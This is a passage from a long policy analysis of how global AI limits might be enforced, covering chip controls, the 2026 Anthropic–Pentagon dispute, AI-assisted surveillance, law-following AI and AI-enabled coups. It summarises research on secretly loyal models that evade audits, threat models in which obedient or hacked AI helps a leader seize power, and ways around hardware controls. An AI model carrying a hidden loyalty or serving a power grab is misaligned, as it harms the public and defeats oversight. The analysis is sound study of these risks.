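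Another proposed limit is to put enforcement features only on specialised AI chips, not on phones or other personal devices. This would not affect most home computers, at least until they could train dangerous models. But a government could still restrict what millions of people do with AI that runs in data centres.

Aarne and Petrie also consider rules that could only become more permissive. Users would not have to fear a future government adding abusive controls, but an enforcer could not tighten the rules as training got cheaper.

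### What was possible in 2026

Most of this hardware does not exist yet. Ansari rated 20 ways to govern AI through hardware in April 2026, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative":

- **Currently deployable:** physical inspections, export controls, and cloud companies cutting off customers.
- **Near-term:** location checks that use software. One estimate puts their cost below $1 million over several years, with a few dozen trusted servers.
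- **Requires research and development:** counters that measure a chip's total computation, guarantee processors and hardware off-switches.
- **Speculative:** control of training runs by several parties' signatures. Nobody has built a prototype.

The safeguard that would divide control of the off-switch among countries is therefore less developed than the off-switch itself. A government in a hurry might deploy chips that need only its own signature and promise to add other countries' keys later.

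Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop this kind of hardware, and four more years to deploy it widely. Nvidia's H100 already has some of the basic parts, including a built-in identity key and a way to check its software. But those features do not protect it from physical attack, and the version Ansari describes cannot yet verify jobs that run across many chips, such as frontier training.

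The enforcer's own security agencies would also be better able to escape the hardware controls than the companies they supervised. Ansari expects companies to look mainly for software flaws, whereas governments have laboratories that can alter a chip's circuits. Governments could not do this to thousands of chips, but they might insert a hidden weakness at the factory.

Cloud companies can already cut off a customer remotely. In 2026, an executive branch that could persuade or frighten the few companies that rent out large clusters would not need new chips to stop a small AI developer.

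### Problems that engineering cannot solve

Ansari calls the privacy, sovereignty and political problems "structural, not incidental". Stronger verification tends to require more information about users. Remote shut-off would concentrate power in a few chip-producing countries, mainly the United States. Central control could also help large AI companies keep out competitors or help an authoritarian government suppress research.

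Better engineering could reduce some of these problems, since a proof that hides a company's code exposes less of the company's private information than an ordinary inspection. But engineers cannot decide which facts a government may demand or who should hold the signing keys.

Petrie and colleagues argue that governments will impose some kind of oversight anyway if they come to consider AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that their chips would make it less intrusive. This is a good argument for verification but a weaker one for discretionary licences, because a government can inspect a data centre without having a switch to turn it off.

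### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US executive needed no special hardware when it used national security powers against the AI company Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic had supplied defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms prohibited them from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

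On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

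Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic (2026) challenged the designations in separate courts.

The government argued that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use its tools. Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The department also claimed that Anthropic might tamper with its models and that its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" made the company untrustworthy.

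#### Two courts, two answers

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivery. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company. The judge doubted that officials feared sabotage, because Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security, and his department kept negotiating with it after the ban. Gellis and Masnick report in *supply chain risk* that the court cancelled the designation and permanently blocked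 the government's actions. But the court said the department could still choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. It found that the department had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also held that Hegseth had not exceeded his constitutional authority, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

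The statutes may explain part of the disagreement. The one in the California case defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The Washington judges also gave more weight to the government's distrust. At the hearing in May, two of them suggested that this distrust and the unpredictability of AI could justify the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the decision "a spectacular overreach" and later dissented.

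Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk.

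On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse notes that the full court has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

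#### What the dispute suggests about an enforcer

The dispute is good evidence that an executive may use security powers to pressure an AI company over a policy disagreement. Officials would have a much stronger threat if they also controlled chip licences. Anthropic lost government business but could still train models and sell them to the public, which it could not have done without licensed chips.

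The timing of the rulings suggests that courts might not always act soon enough to protect a licence holder. Suppose Anthropic's chips had received three-month licences on 27 February and the government had refused to renew them. The California court issued a preliminary order on 26 March, two months before the licences would have expired. But the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, and it did not rule until September. A company that depended on that court would have had to shut down in late May.

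Judges might have acted faster if the company had been about to close. The Washington court refused to intervene in April partly because it saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It weighed that risk against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. An enforcer could make a similar argument about the danger of superintelligence, and that danger might last for decades.

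The government was acting as a customer in this dispute, and courts usually give it more freedom to choose suppliers than to close a business. It was also trying to remove a company's restrictions on AI, so the case is weak evidence of how officials would enforce a treaty limit. Congress could write narrower grounds for refusing a licence than it wrote into the procurement laws.

Domestic checks also had some effect. Former judges, retired military leaders and employees of rival AI companies filed briefs supporting Anthropic. In the California case, government lawyers said that the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, which made it much narrower than Hegseth's original ban. A small company might not have been able to afford the lawsuits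 that produced this concession.

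## How AI could replace the officials whose refusal limits an executive

An executive who controls a chip register or licensing system depends on analysts to read the reports, lawyers to approve the searches, and agents to seize the chips. Any of them might refuse, stall or tell a journalist. If AI did this work, an executive who wanted to misuse the system would need far fewer people to cooperate.

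### Why leaders depend on other people

Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed only 32. A dictator therefore has to worry most about generals, ministers and security chiefs, and avoid orders that would turn too many of them against the regime.

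Coup plotters depend on other people too. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh examined coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed people who had taken part in Ghana's. He argues that most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting other soldiers. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, for example by broadcasting from the national radio station. A small force can succeed if the rest of the army believes them, but a coup can collapse if a few units visibly hold out.

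In a democracy, officials can sometimes stop an order by refusing to sign it. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting US attorney general, refused to certify that President Bush's secret surveillance programme was legal. Two White House officials went to the hospital where the attorney general, John Ashcroft, was recovering from surgery, but he would not sign either. Bush renewed the programme anyway, with his own counsel's signature. After Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and other senior officials prepared to resign, Bush agreed to changes, and the NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk.

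The refusal had limited effect. The NSA kept collecting phone records, and in July the surveillance court let it resume collecting internet records. The public did not hear about the dispute for almost two years. Officials can also use the same methods to obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. But Bush could not ignore the Justice Department, because he needed its leaders to stay.

### Obedient AI and presidential control

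Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe AI systems as singularly loyal if they obey one leader or small group above the law. They don't expect this to happen automatically, since there would be pressure to make government systems follow the law. They give three examples of how it could happen anyway:

- An AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Managers reject stricter ethical limits because these would slow the work.
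- A military rushes robots into service during a confrontation with a rival. Their training tells them to obey both the law and the head of state, but not which comes first.
- A popular president orders agencies to use AI that puts presidential directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but the courts allow it.

A president might replace officials with AI just to have staff who carry out instructions quickly, without planning a coup. A later president could then inherit the system and abuse it. Emergencies make this more likely because other institutions have less time to object. For a state that enforces limits on AI, the emergency might be the leak of a dangerous model.

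Singh's account of coups suggests that loyal military robots would be especially dangerous, because a leader would not have to persuade them that the coup would succeed. Human units could still resist, so the danger depends on how much of the army the robots replace. Forethought's April 2025 report describes AI far more capable than any that existed at the time.

Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that a president could gain a good deal of control with much simpler systems. He is a law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department. Under the "unitary executive" theory, the US Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. Rozenshtein argues that practical limits have restrained presidents more than legal ones have. No president can follow the work of nearly three million employees, who may delay an order, misread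 it or never find out what the president wants.

AI could weaken these limits by reading what employees write. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting body, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort employees' replies to an email offering them a way to resign. Rozenshtein points out that the same method would work on every memo and chat message. An agency could also train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check whether each decision matched the president's views. The model could supply a presidential "opinion" on a question the president had never considered.

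DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, expects a bigger change from using AI to send information up to the president. He imagines a single Oval Office model connected to the agencies' classified data. Most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. In an enforcing state, a president could ask such a model which companies' chips were most vulnerable to a shutdown, and no analyst would have to see the question. DiNapoli notes that constitutional limits on searches would still apply, and that Congress could make funding for the model conditional on a record of every question and answer.

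Rozenshtein also worries about what he calls perfect enforcement. Legislators often set harsh penalties assuming that officials will ignore most minor violations. With AI, officials enforcing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement could detect every late or mistaken report from a chip owner. University laboratories could face penalties for trivial errors if officials punished every violation, while choosing which ones to punish would give officials a legal excuse to go after almost any company they disliked.

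Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* adds that AI workers would probably leak less than people, because governments will design them to keep secrets. Employees and soldiers exposed the My Lai massacre and the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. AI could also act too quickly for a judge to intervene. The article accepts that a more obedient bureaucracy would help an elected president carry out the policies that voters supported.

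These arguments make a stronger case that AI can help monitor officials than that it can secure obedience. Software can already help a president find employees who are stalling, but those employees can still refuse, and dismissing them may attract attention. Federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026, about half of them deployed or in trials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. That total includes tools that help employees as well as any that replace them.

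### How many people it takes to search the data

An enforcer would collect sales records, chip registers and employment histories, and perhaps researchers' messages. In the past, agencies often collected more data than their analysts could use. Ball, who covered the NSA's mass collection for the *Guardian* after the Snowden leak, argues in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that this happened there. AI relieves the shortage of analysts. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing video, in which 20 people with AI do work that used to take 2,000.

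Suppose an enforcement agency wanted to read the messages of the 70,000 or so people who attend top AI conferences, and each of them sent or received 100 a day. That makes 7 million messages a day. If an analyst could read 1,000 a day, the agency would need 7,000 analysts. With a hundredfold productivity gain like Project Maven's, it would need 70.

A smaller staff would also make an illegal search easier to hide. If each of *n* analysts has an independent chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is:

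1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 50% for 7,000 analysts and 0.7% for 70. These numbers are only illustrative, and real colleagues influence one another. A leader could also choose 70 people for their loyalty, which would be much harder with 7,000. But each of the 70 would know more, so a single leak might reveal the whole operation.

A cap on training new models would not prevent this, because existing models can sort and summarise messages. Replacing the agents who make arrests would require much more capable systems.

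### What intelligence agencies were doing in 2026

The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to finish tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster," DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, says the agency wants access to all models but does not intend to replace its analysts, according to GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. He also told an audience in Maryland that a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" that the agency is obeying the law, ExecutiveGov reported. These accounts come from officials describing their own agency's secret work.

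Court opinions give some independent evidence, although the government has redacted much of them. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, examines two approvals by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. In 2023 the court let the NSA use machines to label and organise messages collected under Section 702, the law on surveillance of foreigners abroad. This processing does not count as a search unless the machine shows the information to a person or acts on it. In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool that processes messages as they arrive but shows results only after an analyst enters a search. The note infers that both systems resemble search engines that use language models.

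These approvals keep a person in charge of each search, because the rules require a factual reason before anyone looks at the data. The court was also concerned that a program might put an American on a no-fly list without human involvement. But an analyst with these tools can search far more material and sees only what the software selects. The requirement comes from the rules for Section 702, so it would not automatically apply to a chip register that Congress created under another law.

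In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Military agencies also buy data on Americans' movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant. The article warns that language models can infer political views from ordinary writing, so an analyst could ask one which people in a dataset might join a protest. It documents the contracts and data purchases, but no case of an analyst doing this.

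The written rules became less specific on 5 June, when President Trump cancelled a 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its detailed framework. The replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties but does not explain how. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models erode the rules that protect Americans when agencies conduct foreign surveillance.

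Less is known about Britain. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes from leaks, procurement requests and public statements that the British agencies appear to use AI to make sense of large amounts of public and private data, and can probably use it to map people's relationships, predict their movements and identify targets. It also finds that British law exempts the agencies from many of the rules on AI. The evidence is indirect, Privacy International campaigns against surveillance, and the agencies disclose too little for outsiders to check these conclusions.

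Ball goes further in an explicitly hypothetical scenario. The FBI creates hundreds of AI personas, which spend months building convincing online histories and then join the private chat groups of people organising protests. By the time the protesters march, the police have identified them and loaded their faces into recognition systems. Ball argues that all the necessary technology exists. An enforcer might have a lawful reason to build something similar, since the draft agreement recommends sting operations against chip smugglers, and AI personas could pose as buyers on resale sites.

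The NSA also uses AI to monitor its own analysts, according to the ACLU of Florida. That monitoring could help catch illegal searches or identify an employee who was talking to a reporter.

AI suppliers may restrain agencies in a way that employees cannot. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) argues that current US rules, designed for searchable databases, discourage agencies from building their own models and push them towards commercial ones that are harder to inspect. But a commercial supplier can object to how an agency uses its model, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. An agency that built its own model would have no outside supplier to raise such objections.

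### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best statistical evidence that AI helps a government control its population predates today's language models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition. Its data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog. After unrest in an area, the local government bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras.

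It was harder to show that the technology reduced later protests, because officials bought it where they already expected trouble. The researchers therefore looked at the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside officials' control. Weather that normally encouraged unrest had less effect in places that had bought more facial recognition. Companies that won government contracts also benefited, producing about 49% more software products over the next two years.

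The weather comparison makes the result more convincing but doesn't rule out every other explanation. A city that bought cameras may also have hired more police or censored the internet more heavily. The unrest data come from news reports, which can miss protests that censors keep out of the news. The study also covers street protests, not opposition from a leader's colleagues, who are usually the leader's most dangerous opponents in a one-party state.

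### Watching rivals in a one-party state

Senior officials who want to remove a leader have to find each other and plan in secret. In October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership forced him out with the help of Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB, which should have uncovered the plot. If AI had been analysing officials' calls and travel and reporting directly to Khrushchev, he might have learned of the plot without relying on Semichastny.

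Svolik argues that a dictator's allies can protect themselves only if they notice when the leader is taking power from them and act before it is too late. Regular party meetings and term limits help because a leader who ignores them makes the power grab visible to everyone. Surveillance gives the leader an advantage because it provides more information about the allies while they learn nothing more about the leader.

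Enforcing AI limits would give a Chinese leader new reasons to watch the officials who could refuse orders. A provincial governor might hide a data centre to protect local jobs, and a general might want to keep a military AI project going. Inspectors would have to examine their records and contacts to detect this, and could also learn which governors and generals were meeting privately.

AI might not change much in a country where the leader is already dominant. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled He Weidong, China's second-ranking general, without needing a new AI enforcement system. A leader also needs people to act on what surveillance reveals. In August 1991, hardliners who had detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed the next day. Cheaper surveillance would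 help a leader find disloyal officers, but the leader would still need officers to cooperate unless machines could do their work.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If AI takes over officials' work, its developers could try to make it able to refuse orders, as officials can. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars have proposed "law-following AI", which would carry out instructions unless they were illegal. *Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea to agreements between states. A government's AI agents would follow its instructions unless they would breach a particular treaty. Other countries might then need less intrusive inspections, because they could trust the agents to comply with it.

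An official might ask an AI system to search the chip register for companies that had donated to the opposition. The system would check the request against the law that created the register and refuse. Lawfare raises the possibility that such systems could also report some abuses to Congress and comply automatically with court orders. A human clerk who did the same might lose their career, so in principle an AI system could be a more dependable check.

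The surveillance programme that Comey refused to certify shows how hard it would be to define "illegal" for such a system. In 2001 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the executive what the law allows, secretly advised that the programme was lawful. By early 2004 the office had a new head, who thought part of the programme was unlawful. A system built to follow the office's advice would have begun treating that part as illegal because the office's lawyers had changed.

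Deferring to judges would not have solved the problem either. In 2006, the surveillance court approved bulk collection of phone records based on an interpretation of the law that the public could not read, and an appeals court rejected that interpretation nine years later. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026) warned that AI is adding to the government's analytical power while most of the legal interpretations remain classified. Developers could tell a system to ignore unpublished interpretations, but it might then refuse legitimate secret orders. It would be more practical to have the system notify an independent inspector whenever it relied on an unpublished interpretation.

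Officials may also disagree about who has the final say. When Comey refused to certify the surveillance programme, Bush renewed it with his counsel's signature instead. An AI system in the NSA would have needed a rule for that situation. If the president always prevailed, the system would be close to singularly loyal. If the attorney general prevailed, the president could appoint a different one. The system could wait for a judge to rule when delay was safe, as it often would be in cases involving undeclared chips, but a president would probably demand an exception for emergencies.

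Officials could also get around the rules by lying. Forethought notes that AI systems may have less context than people and be easier to fool. If an official listed an opposition donor as a suspected chip smuggler, a search targeting the donor would look legal. A human analyst might recognise the name and become suspicious, but a system that saw only the case file would have no reason to. Rozenshtein supports research on law-following AI but says nobody has yet worked out how to teach a model what following the law means.

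A treaty would be narrower than a country's whole body of law, so it might be easier to apply, but the United States and China could still disagree about what it means. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests using the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or creating a special body to settle disputes. The treaty could forbid AI agents from supporting coups against governments. That could protect a president from rebellious generals, but it might not stop the president from seizing more power.

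The hardest case is a leader who can have the system retrained. Engineers can train a refusal out of a model, or the leader can switch to a model that never had it. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards this way, but still expects safeguards to help. A leader acting alone could not remove some of them, such as government oversight, and others would be harder to remove if they worked well and people were convinced they were needed. Some leaders might also consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity.

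Retraining would be easier to notice if a court or legislature kept a copy of the approved model. Inspectors could then compare that copy with the model in use and detect any change, but they would need engineers who did not work for the executive, and the executive would have to let them see the version it was really using. The engineers asked to do the retraining could also refuse, unless AI had already replaced them.

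## How the risk of a coup depends on who keeps frontier AI

A leader with obedient AI could still fail to seize power if judges, journalists and opposition parties had AI that was just as capable. They could use it to trace illegal searches, answer propaganda or protect their computers from attack. The terms of a global limit on AI determine who may have such systems, so they affect the leader's chances.

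### The 2025 report on AI-enabled coups

The fullest account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Tom Davidson and two colleagues. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. They don't say how many leaders would attempt a coup, and they think the most plausible coup leader would at first want much less power.

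A leader would gain from the number of AI workers as well as from their skill. The report cites an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing as efficiently as a brain does, the number of human-equivalent copies the company could run would lie between:

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million

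10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

Even the lower figure would give one person a very large staff of experts.

Besides AI that openly obeys one leader, the report identifies two conditions that would make a coup easier: secret loyalty and exclusive access.

An AI system has a **secret loyalty** if it serves someone other than the people it appears to serve. It would work normally until it had a chance to help that person. The head of an AI company is best placed to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the development and few people see the work. Outside auditors whose AI is weaker than the company's might miss the loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. Tests of the models' behaviour mostly missed the loyalty, although checks of the training data could find it.

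A head of government might not need to hide an AI system's loyalty. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson points out that a president can argue openly that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. A company that hid a loyalty in its models would have to worry that someone might invent a test years later that detects it.

A small group has **exclusive access** if nobody else can use AI nearly as capable as theirs. Rising costs could drive most developers out, or one developer could pull ahead by using AI to automate its research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months after full automation would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A rival four months behind would then face a gap like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Access could also narrow inside the leading developer. Security rules might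 keep staff away from the strongest systems while the chief executive, or a head of government, demanded to use them without monitoring.

Global limits could create the same gap by law, if they stopped everyone except one developer or one state.

### How a small group could use these advantages

If an army relied heavily on autonomous weapons, plotters could gain control of them through the chain of command, a secret loyalty built into them, or hacking. They might need only a fraction of the weapons, just as 60 soldiers were enough to depose President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Hackers could take over some systems and disable others that might intervene. If most of the weapons shared the same software, a single flaw could be enough to do both.

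A group with exclusive access might instead design its own weapons and build them secretly in automated factories. This is the most speculative route, since it requires AI and robots that can do nearly all the work.

AI could also speed up democratic backsliding. In one scenario from the Forethought report, a head of state puts all frontier AI under a new agency, citing national security, and becomes the only person able to use the agency's best AI system for political strategy. The ruling party wins landslide elections. The leader then stages a cyber attack, blames it on a foreign power, claims emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. The first step in this scenario closely resembles some proposals for making AI safer.

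Davidson is less sure that exclusive access to frontier AI would be enough for a coup without loyal AI in the army or government. He thinks a leader would mainly use that access to get advice on how to have loyal systems adopted.

### A president who refuses to leave

Suppose that a democratic president has reached the constitutional term limit and wants to stay in office. The president also directs the agency that enforces global limits on AI. To succeed, the president has to:

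1. identify the officials, officers and journalists most likely to resist;
2. find a legal pretext and a political strategy for staying;
3. gain enough armed force to act, and keep other units from intervening;
4. prevent opponents from using equally capable AI; and
5. hold on to power when other countries object.

The agency's records and informants would help with the first step under any kind of limit. The other steps depend much more on who keeps frontier AI. The table shows how three designs would work if everyone obeyed the rules, and it covers the national and international versions of the single project separately.

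| Design | Most capable systems | Who may run them | Who could notice misuse | Who else has comparable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban that binds the enforcer | Models from before the ban, and later ones below the cap | Companies, governments and the public, with supervision of large clusters | Foreign inspectors, companies and users | Most other countries and many organisations |
| One national project | The project's own models, which may exceed the cap | People whom the project's leaders approve | Its staff and overseers | Nobody |
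| One international project | The project's own models, which may exceed the cap | People whom the member governments approve | Staff and officials from several countries | Nobody outside the project |
| One state keeps frontier AI | Models that its companies or government develop | Its government, companies and their customers | Staff, customers and rival companies | Possibly other domestic developers, but no foreign ones |

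### A ban that binds the enforcer

Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, the United States and China would stop advancing AI themselves and prevent everyone else from advancing it. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. The president in the scenario would therefore have no AI with superhuman strategic ability, and the opposition could use models about as good as the government's. That would make the second and fourth steps much harder.

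Finding likely opponents would still be easy, because a cap on training does not limit how many copies of existing models a government runs.

The effect on armed force is less clear. The draft targets general-purpose AI and exempts narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so an army could probably keep developing autonomous drones. Davidson told AXRP that a president with a loyal robot army would not need brilliant advice. Robots that could do everything soldiers do might require more capable AI than the ban allowed, but governments that wanted to prevent a coup by robot army would be safer with a separate rule on military AI.

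The president could also break the ban. The draft leaves AI chips in supervised data centres, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a country could use them to resume development quickly. Suppose that the president expelled the Chinese inspectors from sites with a million H100-equivalents, and that engineers could make all the chips train one model together. At the draft's assumed speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the cap, would take:

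10²⁷ ÷ (9.9 × 10²⁰) ≈ 1 million seconds, or 12 days

If other countries kept to the ban, the president might soon have exclusive access to frontier AI. But China would know at once that its inspectors had gone, and could resume its own training, impose sanctions or attack the data centres. The president would also need skilled engineers to cooperate, and one large training run might not produce AI good enough to help with a coup.

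A hidden project would give China less warning. The agency that searched for undeclared chips at home would answer to the president, who could tell it to ignore a military site. Chinese intelligence and American whistleblowers would then be the main checks.

Coup risk could also return when the ban ended. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, which include creating a single, globally monitored AI project. They add that leaders might first require progress on other problems, including the concentration of power.

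### One national project

In this design, one government-run project continues past the limit and every other developer stops. Supporters hope the project could work carefully without competitors and protect its models from theft.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs a version of this idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at nearly all kinds of thinking. The note considers three main effects:

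- **Racing.** Western companies would no longer have a reason to neglect safety in order to beat each other. But regulation could also slow them down, and competitors sometimes push each other to be safer. China might respond by centralising and speeding up its own work.
- **Theft.** A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and more government help. It would also be a more tempting target, so China might try harder to steal its models.
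- **Power.** The project would have no rival with both the expertise and the motive to expose its abuses. It would have no commercial reason to share its best systems, and it would work closely with one president.

The paper concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A government could require the project to share its models, but no pressure comparable to competition would stop it from reversing that policy later.

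How much risk of a coup is acceptable depends on how dangerous AI itself is likely to be. The note puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. Someone who thought it much higher might accept more risk of a coup in exchange for careful development. The note also assumes that China keeps working on AGI. If global limits stopped China too, the national project could go more slowly, but no foreign developer could check its power or compete with it.

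A national project would make almost every step easier for the president in the scenario. The law would already have stopped opponents from building comparable AI. The president could use the project's AI to plan political strategy and search for gaps in the constitution, and probably only the project's staff and overseers would notice. If the project also supplied the armed forces' AI, a secret loyalty or a flaw in its software could affect all of their systems at once. As Davidson told AXRP, having two developers would allow one company's AI to control a robot while the other's had the power to shut it down.

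He thinks a very well designed centralised project could carry less risk of a coup than the loosely regulated industry of 2025, but that several well-regulated projects would be safer still.

#### Safety features for a US project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI but asks how it could reduce the risks if it did. After interviewing experts, she proposes seven features:

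1. Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities quickly, and could raise objections anonymously through a representative.
2. Staff or leaders could order an emergency pause, and work would have to stop at agreed levels of risk.
3. A board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to approve or block new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems.
4. Internal auditors and a separate risk team would check the project's work.
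5. A geopolitics division would prepare for crises such as stolen models, foreign attacks and "internal power grabs".
6. Another group would develop ways to verify international limits on AI.
7. The board would set limits on how much research AI could do without people.

Most of these features deal with accidents, foreign enemies or loss of control. They would also help against a rogue project director, because staff could appeal to people outside the director's control. They would do less to stop a president. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, certain executive officials, the auditors and the risk team. If the president had chosen those people and was planning a power grab, a warning about it might go to the president.

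The board is probably the best protection, because Congress would give it the power to refuse. But the Supreme Court has ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies, so a president might be able to replace anyone who objected.

A national project might begin without a vote in Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train frontier AI, though it is disputed whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

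### A project run by several governments

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a project run by a coalition of democracies and modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites together. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project, and countries that refused to stop would lose AI-related trade.

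The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Changing an AI system's basic instructions, releasing models and making decisions about deployment would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If engineers could make it work, each founder would also hold part of every encrypted model, and six would have to agree before anyone could unlock it.

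The president would therefore need the support of at least five of the other eight governments to obtain a version that obeyed only the White House. Forethought argues that this makes abuse less likely, because each country would fear domination by the others and few democratic leaders want to become dictators.

This gives less protection if the partners are less independent. If each of the other eight leaders separately had a 10% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least five would agree would be about 1 in 2,300. If threats or favours raised each leader's chance to 40%, the chance of getting at least five would rise to about 17%. A president could offer military protection or cheap access to AI, and might describe the request as a routine security measure.

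The president could also send soldiers to the American data centres. The kill switches are meant for this situation, but would work only if foreign leaders used them before the soldiers disabled them. Splitting the stored models might not be enough either, since a model already running has to be usable at the site.

An international project would have other drawbacks. It would probably be slower and more bureaucratic than a national one, and more people could leak or steal its work. Forethought thinks it would be more feasible than a project led by the United Nations but less legitimate and less likely to include China. If China stayed out, the coalition would have to persuade it to stop, force it to stop, or race against it.

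### One state that keeps frontier AI for itself

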